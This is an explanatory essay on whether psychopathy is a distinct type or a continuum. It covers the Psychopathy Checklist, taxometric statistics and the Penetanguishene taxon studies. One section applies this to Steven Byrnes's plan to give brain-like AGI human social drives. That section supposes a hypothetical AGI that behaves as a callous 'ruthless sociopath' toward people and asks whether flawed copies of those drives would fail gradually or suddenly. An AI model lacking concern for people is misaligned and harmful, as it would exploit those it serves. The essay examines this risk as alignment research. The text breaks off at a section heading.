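# Is psychopathy a type or a matter of degree, and would an imperfect copy of human social instincts fail by degrees?

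## Psychopathy and the question of kind or degree

Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes callousness, manipulativeness, impulsivity and antisocial conduct. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether psychopaths are a distinct class of people, with some cause at work in them that is absent in everyone else, or just the people who have the highest levels of traits that everyone has to some degree. The dispute matters to courts, which sometimes have to decide whether a defendant is a psychopath, and to researchers looking for causes. It also bears on a proposal in AI safety to give artificial agents motives modelled on human social instincts, the innate drives that make other people's feelings and opinions matter to us. Any copy of these instincts would contain errors, which might produce an agent somewhat colder than most people or an agent of another type altogether.

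### From Cleckley's description to Hare's checklist

According to Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *A Primer On Psychopathy* (2011), histories of psychopathy usually start with the French physician Philippe Pinel and his *manie sans délire*, loosely "insane but not delirious". The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley did the most to shape the modern picture, with his book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). His 16 criteria include superficial charm, dishonesty, egocentricity, poverty of emotion, an absence of guilt and anxiety, and practical failings such as not planning ahead and not learning from punishment. Cleckley did not consider crime central to psychopathy. As Lilienfeld (1994) recounts in *Conceptual Problems in the Assessment of Psychopathy*, he argued that many psychopaths have no history of antisocial behaviour and that some work in respected professions such as politics and entertainment.

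The American Psychiatric Association took a similar position in its 1968 diagnostic manual, stating that a record of offences was not enough for the diagnosis. In the 1980 edition, it defined antisocial personality disorder mainly by a history of antisocial acts. Supporters of that approach argued that Cleckley's criteria required so much inference that two raters would often disagree. The two definitions identify different numbers of people. Lilienfeld cites 1983 figures in which 39% of criminals met the 1980 criteria for antisocial personality disorder, while 28% to 30% of inmates counted as psychopaths.

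Those figures came from Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist who in 1980 had turned Cleckley's description into a rating instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist. Its revision, the PCL-R, is now the standard measure in prisons and forensic hospitals. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their files and scores each of 20 items as 0 (absent), 1 (present to some degree) or 2 (clearly present), for a total between 0 and 40. Most items fall into four facets, which pair up into two broader factors. The table follows the grouping in *Rational, emotional, or both*, a study of psychopathy and moral decisions.

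| Factor | Facet | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | Interpersonal | Superficial charm; grandiosity; pathological lying; manipulation and deceit |
| Factor 1 | Affective | Lack of remorse and guilt; shallow affect; lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility |
| Factor 2 | Lifestyle | Proneness to boredom; impulsivity; irresponsibility; parasitic lifestyle; lack of realistic long-term goals |
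| Factor 2 | Antisocial | Poor behavioural control; early conduct problems; juvenile delinquency; revocation of conditional release; criminal versatility |

Factor 1 therefore runs from 0 to 16 points and Factor 2 from 0 to 20. Two further items belong to no facet and supply the last 4 points of the total. People with the same total can have very different traits. Someone with every available point outside Factor 1 needs only 6 of its 16 points to reach 30, while someone with full marks on Factor 1 and the two separate items needs only half the points on Factor 2. This matters for comparisons with machines because an artificial agent has no juvenile record or parole history, so the comparison has to rest mostly on Factor 1, and above all on the affective facet.

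Researchers usually apply the word "psychopath" to people who score 30 or more, a cutoff set by convention. Guay, Ruscio and colleagues (2007) explain in *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy* that this score agreed best with overall judgements of who was a psychopath. Hare, a co-author of the paper, meant the total to show how closely a person resembles a prototype, and accepted that there were good arguments for using the scores as a continuous measure instead.

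Researchers also use other cutoffs. *Psychopathic traits and offender characteristics*, a study of adolescent boys who had killed, gives 26 as a common choice in Scandinavian research, and some researchers use 25 when they have only files to work from. The choice greatly affects how many people are classed as psychopaths. In the sample of young violent offenders in *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, 4.2% were psychopaths at a cutoff of 30 and 15.2% at a cutoff of 25. Lowering the cutoff by five points more than triples the number of psychopaths, even though the offenders are the same.

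Rating error blurs the line further. Guay and colleagues pooled PCL-R ratings of 4,865 male prisoners in Canada and the United States. The mean total was 21.9, with a standard deviation of 7.9, and 19% of the men scored 30 or more. The reliability of a single rating was .86, where 1 means perfect agreement between raters. These figures imply a standard error of measurement of 7.9 × √(1 − .86), or about 3 points, so one rater may easily give a man 28 where another gives him 31. Agreement was also weaker on Factor 1 (.75), which includes traits such as shallow emotion, than on Factor 2 (.85), which includes items that are easier to judge, such as revoked parole.

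Children rarely have the long record of conduct that much of Factor 2 requires, so researchers often look instead at callous-unemotional traits, meaning low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion. These traits correspond closely to the affective facet in adults. Some researchers use questionnaires such as the Antisocial Process Screening Device, which has versions for parents and for the young people themselves. Hare's checklist also has a youth version for offenders aged 12 to 18. Measures of callous-unemotional traits come closer than any others in this field to describing what an agent that did not care about people would lack, because they leave out most of the impulsivity and crime that count toward a PCL-R total.

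### A class in nature and a line on a scale

A person with Down syndrome has a third copy of chromosome 21. Apart from rare cases in which only some of the body's cells carry the extra copy, a person either has it or does not, and this would be true even if no physician had ever defined the syndrome. Tallness, by contrast, is a matter of degree. A basketball coach may call everyone over 190 centimetres tall, but people of 189 and 191 centimetres differ no more in height than people of 179 and 181, and a cutoff of 185 would have been just as correct.

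Psychologists cannot observe callousness directly, so they have to infer the form of the underlying variable from ratings and questionnaire answers. That form is the *latent structure* of the measurements. It may consist of separate classes, continuous dimensions or a mixture of both. A class that exists in nature is a *taxon*, and the people outside it are its *complement*. A trait is *dimensional* if people vary along it by degree, with no natural break between groups. Researchers disagree about which structure psychopathy has. The PCL-R cutoff cannot settle the dispute, because a researcher can draw a cutoff whether the variable is categorical or continuous.

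Blurred boundaries don't settle the question either, because a taxon can produce overlapping scores. People with Down syndrome differ a good deal from one another, and on many single tests some of them score like people without it. The boundaries of psychiatric diagnoses are nearly always fuzzy, and Lilienfeld points out that measurement error and differences in environment can make the signs of a condition unreliable whatever its underlying structure.

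Cleckley left the question open. Guay and colleagues use "taxon" to mean a non-arbitrary class with a particular causal structure, most clearly a distinct pathology with a distinct cause. They therefore argued that researchers should have some evidence of specific causes before looking for a taxon, and they thought psychopathy met that standard. Earlier work had linked it to genetic influences, to anomalies in the amygdala (a brain region involved in fear and other emotions) and to unusual responses to other people's sadness or fear. These findings make a taxon plausible, but they fit a continuum just as well, since the anomalies could also vary by degree.

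The answer matters in court. The PCL-R was the most commonly cited measure of psychopathy in criminal proceedings when Guay and colleagues wrote, and its scores are used in formulas that predict violence. In proceedings to commit sexual offenders to an institution, the outcome can depend on whether the person "is or is not" a psychopath. If psychopathy is dimensional, that question has no true answer, just as there is no true answer to whether a man of 188 centimetres is tall. Guay and colleagues therefore advised lawyers to call a defendant "high on measures of psychopathy", a phrase less likely to persuade a jury that the person is different in kind. They also favoured using the full score in risk formulas instead of a yes-or-no classification.

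Lilienfeld argued that the answer affects how researchers should study psychopathy. If it were a taxon, they should look for a cause that is either present or absent, such as a dominant gene, and compare people on either side of a well-chosen cutoff. If it were dimensional, they should work out which personality dimensions make it up and keep everyone's exact score. Splitting a continuous scale into high and low groups discards information and weakens statistical tests, and Lilienfeld suspected that this practice explained a number of the field's negative findings.

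### Human social instincts as a starting point for artificial motives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, studies brain-like AGI, his term for a hypothetical artificial general intelligence whose learning and motivation work by algorithms like those of the human brain. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes his picture of the brain as two interacting systems. One, which includes the cortex, learns from experience and can do little that is useful at birth. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by evolution and sends the signals from which the first learns. The counterpart of this second system in an artificial agent is the *reward function*, which scores what happens as good or bad. Byrnes writes in *Social drives 1* that the human reward function scores pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and that it has dozens of other entries.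 Programmers would write the reward function of a brain-like AGI, but the agent would acquire its wants by learning from the rewards.

Byrnes regards the choice of reward function as by far the most important point at which programmers could intervene. Human reward functions sometimes lead to compassion, helpfulness and respect for norms, so in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he takes them as a "jumping-off point" for designing artificial ones. He would adapt two drives, which he calls Sympathy Reward (reward from others' pleasure) and Approval Reward (reward from others thinking well of oneself). He does not want an exact copy of human drives and would rather omit some, such as bloodlust and status-seeking. The scenario he plans for begins with a brain-like AGI that lacks good motives of this kind and behaves as a "ruthless sociopath". His plan assumes that large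 language models will not scale to true general intelligence. He expects that they won't, but concedes in the Asterisk essay that if they do, his theory has little relevance to AI safety.

If psychopathy shades off gradually into ordinary human character, the proposal may look fairly safe even when the engineers get some of it wrong. The argument for that hope can be reconstructed in four premises, though Byrnes should not be held to them:

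1. Psychopathic traits vary by degree among people.
2. That variation reflects graded differences in the strength of prosocial motives, that is, of wanting others to fare well, or wanting to treat them well, for more than one's own advantage.
3. Errors in an artificial copy of human social instincts would resemble the differences among people.
4. Weaker prosocial motives worsen conduct in proportion.

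It would follow that an imperfect copy would be somewhat more callous than people are, and would not be a different type of agent.

Premise 1 is a claim about latent structure, not causes, and psychologists have tested it directly with statistical procedures built to detect taxa. Premise 2 proposes a cause, and Byrnes holds a similar view. When a reader asked in the comments on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) whether sociopaths are as they are because their Approval Reward is very weak, Byrnes replied "Basically yes" and included Sympathy Reward as well. But the traits could vary smoothly even if Premise 2 were wrong. For example, some people might reach a high score mainly through poor impulse control, with their concern for others more or less intact.

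Byrnes himself gives grounds to doubt premise 3, which moves from people to machines. In the twelfth post of his *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he writes that agents with social instincts would almost certainly fall well outside the human range on at least some dimensions. They would probably not grow up in a human body and a human community. Their designers would also have an incomplete account of the brain; he suggests they might realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social intuitions and behaviour. He concludes that designers would need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience together produce moral motives, because they could not simply observe how people behave and expect the same of the agent. He says nobody has yet written the textbook that would set out this theory.

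Premise 4 is about what an agent does, so findings about how traits are distributed cannot establish it. A motive may weaken gradually while the behaviour it supports stays the same for a long time and then suddenly fails, just as a rope losing its strands one at a time still carries its load until it snaps.

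## How statistics can tell a type from a continuum

A histogram of callousness scores can't reliably test Premise 1, that psychopathic traits vary by degree among people, because the number of humps doesn't show whether the scores come from separate classes or a continuum. When two classes are equally large and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, the histogram has two humps only if the class averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Otherwise the curves merge into one broad hump. A small class is even harder to see, because its members do little more than lengthen the upper tail of everyone else's scores. A continuum can also produce two humps if the sample leaves out the middle. For example, a researcher who combined the scores of university students and maximum-security inmates might well find two humps whatever the structure of callousness.

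Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, looked instead at how several measurements relate to one another. He set out this approach in technical reports starting in 1965. He was interested in schizotypy, a personality pattern linked to schizophrenia, which he suspected was a taxon. In *Bootstraps Taxometrics*, Meehl (1995) insisted that the choice between categories and dimensions was an empirical question and "not a matter of convention or preference".

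### Correlations where two classes mix

Ruscio (2015), in *Taxometrics*, explains Meehl's idea using women and men as the two classes. Women on average have higher voices than men and are more sensitive to nonverbal signals. Even if these two traits are unrelated among women and unrelated among men, they will correlate in a mixed group, because women tend to score higher on both. Indicators that separate two classes therefore correlate much more where the classes mix than within either class.

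MAXCOV, short for maximum covariance, turns this into a test. It needs three indicators, here height, voice pitch and nonverbal sensitivity. The researcher sorts everyone by height, divides them into successive groups called windows, such as tenths of the sample, and calculates the covariance of the other two indicators in each window. (Covariance measures how far two variables rise and fall together; a correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1.) The shortest tenth are mostly women and the tallest tenth mostly men, so the covariance is low at both ends. It peaks where the numbers of men and women are closest to equal. The researcher doesn't need to know anyone's sex. In a study of psychopathy, the researcher might sort prisoners by impulsivity and check whether the covariance of callousness and deceitfulness peaks at some level of impulsivity.

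The height of the peak follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the share of a window that belongs to the taxon, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between the class averages on the two remaining indicators. Taxon members then average (1 − *p*)D₁ and (1 − *p*)D₂ above the window's means, while complement members average *p*D₁ and *p*D₂ below them. Multiplying each pair of deviations and weighting by the size of the class gives *p*(1 − *p*)²D₁D₂ + (1 − *p*)*p*²D₁D₂, which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*)D₁D₂. Covariance inside the taxon (C₁) and inside the complement (C₂) adds to this in proportion to their shares:

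Covariance in a window = *p*(1 − *p*)D₁D₂ + *p*C₁ + (1 − *p*)C₂

Suppose the classes differ by 2 standard deviations on both indicators, and the indicators don't covary within either class. A window split evenly between the classes has a covariance of .5 × .5 × 2 × 2 = 1.0. A window with one taxon member in ten has a covariance of .1 × .9 × 2 × 2 = .36. The table also shows the values for classes that differ by only 1.25 standard deviations.

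| Share of the window in the taxon | Covariance, differences of 2 | Covariance, differences of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| .1 | .36 | .14 |
| .3 | .84 | .33 |
| .5 | 1.00 | .39 |
| .7 | .84 | .33 |
| .9 | .36 | .14 |

A continuum gives a flat line. If a single bell-shaped trait lies behind all three indicators and correlates .7 with each, then within every window of scores on the first indicator, the trait keeps 1 − .7², or .51, of its variance. The covariance of the other two indicators is therefore .7 × .7 × .51, or about .25, in every window.

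The peak produced by a taxon need not be in the middle of the curve. If only a tenth of the sample belongs to the taxon, and the two classes differ by 2 standard deviations on the sorting variable, the classes are evenly mixed about 94% of the way up the sample. If the graph divides the sample into tenths, the curve rises to its last point without falling again. Some continua produce curves of this shape too, which has caused much of the trouble in interpreting taxometric results.

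Meehl and his colleagues tested the method on known classes before relying on it to find unknown ones. In *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa, IV*, Golden and Meehl (1973) tested it on the two sexes, using three scales from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire.

### MAXEIG, MAMBAC and L-Mode

MAXEIG, for maximum eigenvalue, extends MAXCOV to any number of indicators. The researcher again sorts people by one indicator, but uses overlapping windows, usually with 90% overlap, and examines all the remaining indicators at once. In each window, the program builds a table of the remaining indicators' variances and covariances, replaces the variances on the diagonal with zeros, and calculates the table's largest eigenvalue, which summarises how strongly the indicators covary as a set. With two remaining indicators and a positive covariance, the eigenvalue equals the covariance. With three remaining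 indicators whose covariances are all 1.0, it is 2.0. The researcher plots the eigenvalues across the windows and interprets the curve as in MAXCOV, where a peak suggests two classes and a flat line suggests a continuum.

MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut") needs only two indicators. The researcher sorts people by their scores on one indicator and makes a cut near the bottom. She then takes the average score on the other indicator for people above the cut and subtracts the average for people below it. She repeats this as she moves the cut up in steps, and the differences form a curve. In *Taxometric Analysis*, Ruscio and Wang (2022) give 50 cuts as the default in their software, with at least 25 people beyond the first and last cuts.

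Two classes produce a curve that peaks near the cut that separates them best. Suppose the classes are equal in size and differ by 2 standard deviations on both indicators, and the indicators are uncorrelated within each class. With a cut midway between the class averages, the group above is 84% taxon and the group below is 16% taxon, so they differ on the second indicator by 2 × (.84 − .16), or about 1.4. A cut near the bottom has only complement members below it and an even mixture above, so the difference falls to about 1.0. A continuum produces a bowl-shaped curve. For two bell-shaped indicators that correlate at .5, the difference is .80 with the cut at the average and 1.21 with the cut two standard deviations above or below it, because an extreme cut compares a few extreme people with everyone else.

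L-Mode, or latent mode, returns to the histogram. It combines three or more indicators by factor analysis, which estimates what they have in common, and plots the distribution of people's scores on the main factor. Combining the indicators averages out much of their error. If four indicators each separate the classes by 2 standard deviations and are unrelated within each class, their sum separates the classes by 4, which is more than enough to produce two humps. A continuum is expected to produce one hump, but it can produce two if the sample leaves out people in the middle.

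Meehl wanted several procedures to agree before anyone drew a conclusion. MAXCOV and MAXEIG work in such similar ways that their agreement is weak evidence, so researchers now usually run one of the two alongside MAMBAC and L-Mode. Four indicators yield 12 MAMBAC curves, one for each ordered pair, and researchers typically average them.

### Comparison data and the CCFI

For decades, researchers judged these curves by eye. In *Taxometric Analysis*, Meehl and Yonce (1996) published model MAXCOV curves from artificial data, as they had for MAMBAC two years earlier. Later researchers compared their own curves with the taxonic and dimensional models to see which they resembled more. But real data rarely matched the bell curves used to generate the models. A missing peak was also hard to interpret, since the trait could be continuous or the indicators could be too weak to reveal a class.

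In 2007 Ruscio and two colleagues proposed making new model curves for every study. A program creates two artificial populations, one dimensional and one categorical, that share the sample's main features, including the distribution of each indicator and the correlations among them. To build the categorical population, the researcher first sorts the real cases into a provisional taxon and complement. Guay and colleagues, for example, used the PCL-R cutoff of 30. The program simulates each group separately and merges the results. It then draws many samples of the original size from both populations and analyzes them the same way as the real data. If the two sets of artificial curves look alike, the data can't distinguish a type from a continuum. If they differ, a real curve that follows the dimensional set is positive evidence for a continuum.

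The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) expresses the result as a number. The program calculates the real curve's misfit to dimensional data by squaring the gap between it and the average dimensional curve at each point on the graph, averaging the squares, and taking the square root. It calculates the misfit to taxonic data the same way, using the taxonic curve.

CCFI = misfit to dimensional data ÷ (misfit to dimensional data + misfit to taxonic data)

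Suppose the real curve's misfit is .03 with the dimensional curve and .08 with the taxonic one. The CCFI is then .03 ÷ (.03 + .08), or .27, which favours a continuum. Swapping the misfits would give .73 and favour a taxon. The index measures only relative fit, so misfits of .30 and .80 would also give .27, although the real curve would then resemble neither of the others very closely. Researchers therefore need to look at the graphs too.

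CCFI values near .50 support neither structure. Many researchers draw no conclusion between .40 and .60, while others use a narrower zone of .45 to .55 and accept a few more errors. According to Ruscio, the narrower zone worked well in a test on 100,000 artificial samples when researchers averaged the CCFIs from MAXCOV, MAMBAC and L-Mode. They set aside 5.2% of the samples as ambiguous and classified 99.4% of the rest correctly. Every sample came from one of the two models being compared, so the test cannot show how the index behaves when neither model is correct.

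### Conditions for a fair test

A curve can reveal a taxon only if the indicators separate its members well from nonmembers. Ruscio and Wang recommend that the two groups differ by at least 1.25 standard deviations on each indicator. At that difference, the peak in the worked example shrinks from 1.0 to .39, which sampling error can easily obscure in a small study. *Persistently ambiguous*, a taxometric study of suicidal thoughts, left out two weak items, including a question about control over such thoughts that separated the provisional groups by −0.01 standard deviations.

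Indicators should correlate only weakly within each class, and Ruscio and Wang suggest a ceiling of about .30. Equal covariance within both classes raises the whole MAXCOV curve by the same amount, so the peak stands out less, while unequal covariance tilts the curve. Questionnaires are especially prone to within-class correlations because people who like to make a good impression shade many answers in the same direction, whichever class they belong to. Guay and colleagues thought two earlier self-report studies of psychopathy might have missed a taxon for this reason.

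The sample should also usually include at least 300 people, with at least 50 of them, and at least a tenth of the sample, belonging to the suspected taxon. A survey of the general public could therefore miss a rare type. Each indicator should also have at least four possible values. A single PCL-R item has three, which is one reason to add items into facet scores. Simulations suggest that exceeding one condition can make up for falling modestly short of another.

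Passing these checks is not evidence for a taxon. The researcher calculates the differences between groups from a provisional split, and splitting any continuous scale into high and low scorers produces two groups that differ a good deal.

### How a continuum can look like two classes

A *pseudo-taxon* is an apparent class produced by the way researchers chose, rated or measured people. The simplest cause is a sample that mixes different groups, such as students and prisoners. If the two groups differ on average in callousness, deceitfulness and impulsivity, the covariance formula applies to them just as it would to two natural classes. The curve peaks where the groups mix, and the apparent taxon is the prison sample. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the analysis within each group, or by checking whether the people assigned to the taxon come mainly from one source.

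Hilbert, Wilfley and colleagues (2010), in *Clarifying Boundaries of Binge Eating Disorder and Psychiatric Comorbidity*, reported a taxon in a sample of 151 women who met every criterion for binge eating disorder and 361 women with no history of clinically significant eating disorder symptoms. The sample left out women with milder eating problems, who would fill the gap between the two groups if the disorder were continuous. All 24 people who judged the curves without knowing the hypothesis saw a taxon, and 124 of the 158 women assigned to it came from the binge eating group. The disorder may be a taxon, but a continuum with its middle removed could have given the same result.

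Raters' expectations can have a similar effect. Someone who believes that psychopaths are a distinct type may decide early in an interview that a prisoner is one and score the remaining items to match. The risk is greater when raters work from files alone, because a rater who finds nothing about remorse may guess from what the file records about lying or violence. Guay and colleagues argued that such guesses can lower the covariance within the supposed classes and raise it across the whole sample, which is the pattern that taxometric procedures are designed to detect.

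Yes-or-no items can produce a peak even when the trait is continuous. In windows where almost everyone answers no, or almost everyone answers yes, an item hardly varies, so it can hardly covary with anything. Covariance can be large only in the windows between. Some researchers have created this problem by reducing finer scores to two values. Ruscio's *Taxometric analysis with dichotomous indicators* showed that an adapted form of MAXCOV can still distinguish a type from a continuum if the sample is particularly large and the items separate the groups well.

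Skew is the hardest of these problems for research on psychopathy, because most people score low on measures of cruelty or crime and a few score very high. People in the lower windows are bunched near the bottom of every scale, while those in the upper windows are widely spread out. Covariance then rises from left to right even on a continuum, just as it would for a small taxon. Haslam and Cleland (1996), in *Robustness of taxometric analysis with skewed indicators*, found that MAXCOV seldom produced spurious taxa even with considerable skew, but warned that small taxa and skewed continua were easy to confuse. Simulated comparison data help because both artificial populations have the same skew as the real sample. They can't correct for a sample that leaves out the middle or a rater who fills gaps by guessing, because the program uses the scores as given.

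### Mixture models and recent criticism

Latent class analysis starts with a number of classes chosen by the researcher. A program then estimates how large each class is and how likely its members are to show each trait. Stamovlasis, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2018), in *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, explain the method's central assumption, which is that traits are unrelated within a class. Suppose a fifth of people belong to a class in which each of three traits has a probability of .8, and that the probability is .1 for everyone else. About 10% of people will show all three traits, compared with 1.4% if the traits were unrelated in the whole population. In the model, this excess comes entirely from the mixture of classes.

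The method can handle three or more classes, whereas taxometric procedures test for two. But it assumes that classes exist, so it may divide a continuum into low, medium and high groups that differ only in level. Factor mixture models relax this assumption by allowing people to vary continuously within each class. They include an ordinary continuum (one class) and a latent class model (no variation within classes) as special cases, so researchers can compare how well these and the versions in between fit the data. However, factor mixture models depend more on assumptions about the shape of the data. A model that assumes bell curves may add a class merely to account for a long tail.

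Analysts often run both kinds of method. Hilbert and colleagues checked their taxon with latent profile analysis, a version of latent class analysis for continuous scores, and the two methods assigned women to groups in nearly the same way, with a correlation of .98. This agreement supports the taxon less strongly than it seems to, because both analyses used the sample that lacked women with milder eating problems. Stamovlasis and colleagues found less agreement in their 2018 study of children's ideas about science. Latent class analysis produced a set of types, but the taxometric results were ambiguous. Hidegkuti and De Boeck used simulated data to compare another alternative, a modelling framework called DIMCAT, with three taxometric procedures. DIMCAT and L-Mode both performed very well.

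Critics have long complained that taxometrics gives its users too much freedom, from choosing indicators to reading the curves. A 2012 review cited by Ruscio gives this complaint some support. It covered 177 articles in which the original researchers had declared 39% of their findings categorical. After allowing for the age and quality of the studies, the reviewers estimated that the true figure was 14%. Comparison data and the CCFI were meant to reduce this freedom, but researchers must still judge how to sort cases provisionally into taxon and complement. If a psychopathic taxon existed but a PCL-R score of 30 marked its boundary badly, the simulated taxonic curves would represent the wrong class. Ruscio and Wang address this with a *CCFI profile*, which repeats the comparison for taxa of 39 sizes, from 2.5% to 97.5% of the population. In simulations, a weighted average of the results distinguished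 categorical from dimensional structure better than a single CCFI did.

More recent doubts concern the choice between two structures. Stamovlasis, Vaiopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs*, applied the three procedures to surveys of students and teachers. Students' belief in their own abilities looked clearly continuous, with an average CCFI of .18. When they combined several kinds of learning goal, MAMBAC and L-Mode gave .30 and .27, but MAXEIG gave .54. They called that result ambiguous, although the average of .37 would count as dimensional under the usual rule, so interpreting the index still takes some judgement. Defenders of the method see ambiguous results as a strength, because a test that allows them is less likely to force a false conclusion.

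Stamovlasis and colleagues also raise the deeper objection that many continuous models have categorical or mixed counterparts that fit the same data equally well. Refining the CCFI cannot remove this difficulty. Guay and colleagues conceded that evidence against a taxon does not identify which continuous model is right, or how many dimensions it needs. In a 1999 passage reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *Taxometrics using Coherent Cut Kinetics* (2014), Meehl wrote, "No statistic is self-interpreting", and told researchers to weigh taxometric results together with all the other evidence. For psychopathy, that includes evidence about its causes.

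## The studies that reported a distinct psychopathic type

Most of the evidence for a psychopathic taxon comes from Grant Harris, Marnie Rice, Vernon Quinsey and their collaborators, a group with close ties to a psychiatric hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. In *The Crocodile's Tears*, Lalumiere (2006) explained their view to students. He wrote that people are not more or less psychopathic; "they are psychopaths or they are not". On this view, a high score on the Psychopathy Checklist means that a man is very likely to be a psychopath, not that he is very psychopathic, much as a darker line on a pregnancy test is stronger evidence of pregnancy.

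Lalumiere acknowledged that a distinct psychopathic type would be unusual, since most psychological traits lie on a continuum. But he thought psychopaths differed strikingly even from other criminals. They reoffend more often, react less to sad faces and loud noises, and show much the same brain activity for emotional words as for neutral ones. A continuum could also produce all these differences, so the claim that psychopaths are a separate class rests on the taxometric studies and on an evolutionary theory that gives a reason to expect one.

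### Cheating as an evolved strategy

The Penetanguishene group doubts that psychopathy is a disorder, though most psychiatrists regard it as one. The group uses a definition from the theorist Jerome Wakefield, under which a disorder must cause harm and result from a mental mechanism failing to do what it evolved to do. It accepts that psychopaths cause harm, but has found no sign of such a failure. Psychopaths do not have unusually high rates of brain injury, birth complications or other signs of disturbed development. The group suggests that their coldness and deceit may instead be parts of a strategy that once helped their ancestors reproduce by exploiting cooperative people.

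Lalumiere listed three conditions for such a strategy to succeed. Most people had to be cooperative, or cheaters would waste their time on one another. Cheaters had to be able to move between groups, or people would learn that they cheated. And detecting cheaters had to take a lot of effort, or everyone would avoid them.

Under these conditions, natural selection can keep a small share of cheaters in a population. Suppose a cheater has 10% more surviving children than a cooperator when cheaters are almost unknown, and this advantage shrinks by two percentage points for every 1% of the population that cheats. Cheaters will then increase to 5% of the population, where the advantage disappears. Above 5%, they have fewer surviving children than cooperators, so their share falls again. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*.

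Natural selection can produce distinct types. *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder* (2013), a paper from the same group, gives the example of the bluegill sunfish. Some males grow large and guard nests, while others mature early and dart in to fertilise the eggs. A medium-sized male might be too small to hold a nest and too conspicuous to sneak into one. Similarly, a person who cheats but feels a fair amount of guilt might do worse than either a full cheater or a full cooperator, although nobody has shown this.

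However, this balance doesn't require distinct types. The population is in balance when 5% of dealings are dishonest, whether one person in twenty always cheats or everyone cheats one time in twenty. A distinct type also needs a switch, such as a single gene or an early event in development, that sets charm, fearlessness and lack of guilt together. If many genes affect these traits separately, sexual reproduction will keep producing people who have some of them but not others. Del Giudice (2014) places people's reproductive strategies on a continuum from fast to slow, and includes psychopathy among the conditions researchers have studied this way.

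Mealey (1995), in *Primary sociopathy (psychopathy) is a type, secondary is not*, proposed that primary sociopaths are a discrete type with a strong genetic disposition to cheat, while secondary sociopaths vary by degree and turn to cheating mainly because of their circumstances. If she is right, a sample of offenders would contain a small taxon of primary sociopaths and many other people who behave like them.

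Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2012), in *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy*, tested the evolutionary theory on 289 violent offenders. They reasoned that a cheater shaped by natural selection should spare blood relatives, who share many of his genes, whereas a disordered person should be more likely than others to harm them. Offenders with higher PCL-R scores were less likely to have attacked a relative. The association was weak, with a Nagelkerke R² (a measure of how much the score improves prediction) of .06, and it fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers left out 49 men who had lived with relatives. Even a stronger association would not have supported a type, because the analysis used the full range of scores. The same pattern would be expected if people follow an exploitative strategy to different degrees.

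Researchers still disagree about whether the strategy exists. *Is psychopathy a harmful dysfunction?* (2018) defends the frequency-dependent account, while *Is it good to be bad?* reviews the evidence for it and its limitations.

### The 1994 study of offenders' files

Harris, Rice and Quinsey (1994), in *Psychopathy as a Taxon*, studied 653 serious offenders whom a maximum-security institution had assessed or treated. Raters scored the Psychopathy Checklist from the men's files, without interviews. The researchers also coded childhood problems, adult crimes and later offences. They concluded that a taxon, or distinct class, underlay psychopathy, and the childhood problems indicated the same class. The men's adult criminal histories varied continuously and could not have revealed the taxon on their own.

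This last result supports the researchers, because if the supposed taxon were merely the men with the longest criminal records, analyses of adult crimes should have revealed it too. The class seems to depend more on how early a man's bad conduct began. But Guay and colleagues point out that the evidence for a taxon came only from analyses of Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial part of the checklist. Harris, Rice and Quinsey did not find one in Factor 1, which covers callousness, lack of remorse and manipulation.

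The use of files may explain this pattern without any taxon, because ratings made from files alone are open to guesses and expectations that can create a pseudo-taxon. Factor 2 may be especially vulnerable, because files describe arson and assault at length, and a rater who expects to find psychopaths can more easily see one in a vivid account of violence. Marcus, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2006), in *Is antisocial personality disorder continuous or categorical?*, found a possible sign of such an expectation. The individual items followed the total score considerably more closely than they do in the checklist's manual, as they would if raters had decided early on whether each man was a psychopath.

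Krupp and colleagues, a group that included Harris, have since defended ratings made from files. They noted that two raters scoring files from the institution had reached a correlation of .95, and that the scores predicted violence better than is typical. This is a good answer to the complaint that file ratings are unreliable. It doesn't remove the worry about raters' expectations, because two raters who read the same file and share the same idea of a psychopath will agree even when both are guessing.

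The sample raises other problems. It combined different groups of offenders, some selected by matching. Guay and colleagues argued that Harris, Rice and Quinsey should have repeated the analysis within each group, or reported how many members of the taxon came from each. Many of the men were also mentally ill, and Marcus and colleagues suggested that the procedures might have detected Meehl's suspected schizotypy taxon rather than a psychopathy taxon.

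Harris, Rice and Quinsey also used statistical methods that nobody had shown could distinguish a type from a continuum. One was to estimate each man's probability of belonging to the taxon and see whether the estimates clustered near 0 and 1. Estimates can cluster this way even when the trait is a continuum. Suppose there are eight items, each present in 75% of the supposed taxon and 25% of everyone else, and the two groups are equally large. If researchers treat the items as independent, each item a man has triples the odds that he belongs to the taxon, and each item he lacks divides them by three. A man with four items has a probability of 50%, but a man with five has 90% and a man with three has 10%. Small differences in the number of items therefore push the estimates close to 0 or 1, and the effect grows as researchers add items.

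The MAXCOV results are harder to dismiss, but also hard to interpret. Guay and colleagues observed that the covariances were low and varied little, so the apparent peak would look flat on a graph with a longer vertical axis. Low values alone are not evidence against a taxon here, because Harris, Rice and Quinsey had reduced the three-point ratings to two values, and the covariance of two yes-or-no items can never exceed .25. With the percentages in the example above, even a real taxon would raise the curve by only .5 × .5 × .5 × .5, or about .06. Simulated taxonic and dimensional data with the same kind of items would have shown whether the peak was too small for a taxon, but the technique did not yet exist.

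John Edens and colleagues later reported a more damaging result in *Psychopathic, Not Psychopath* (2006). They used the same combination of items with 876 other men and found no taxon.

### Schoolboys and a second look at the offenders

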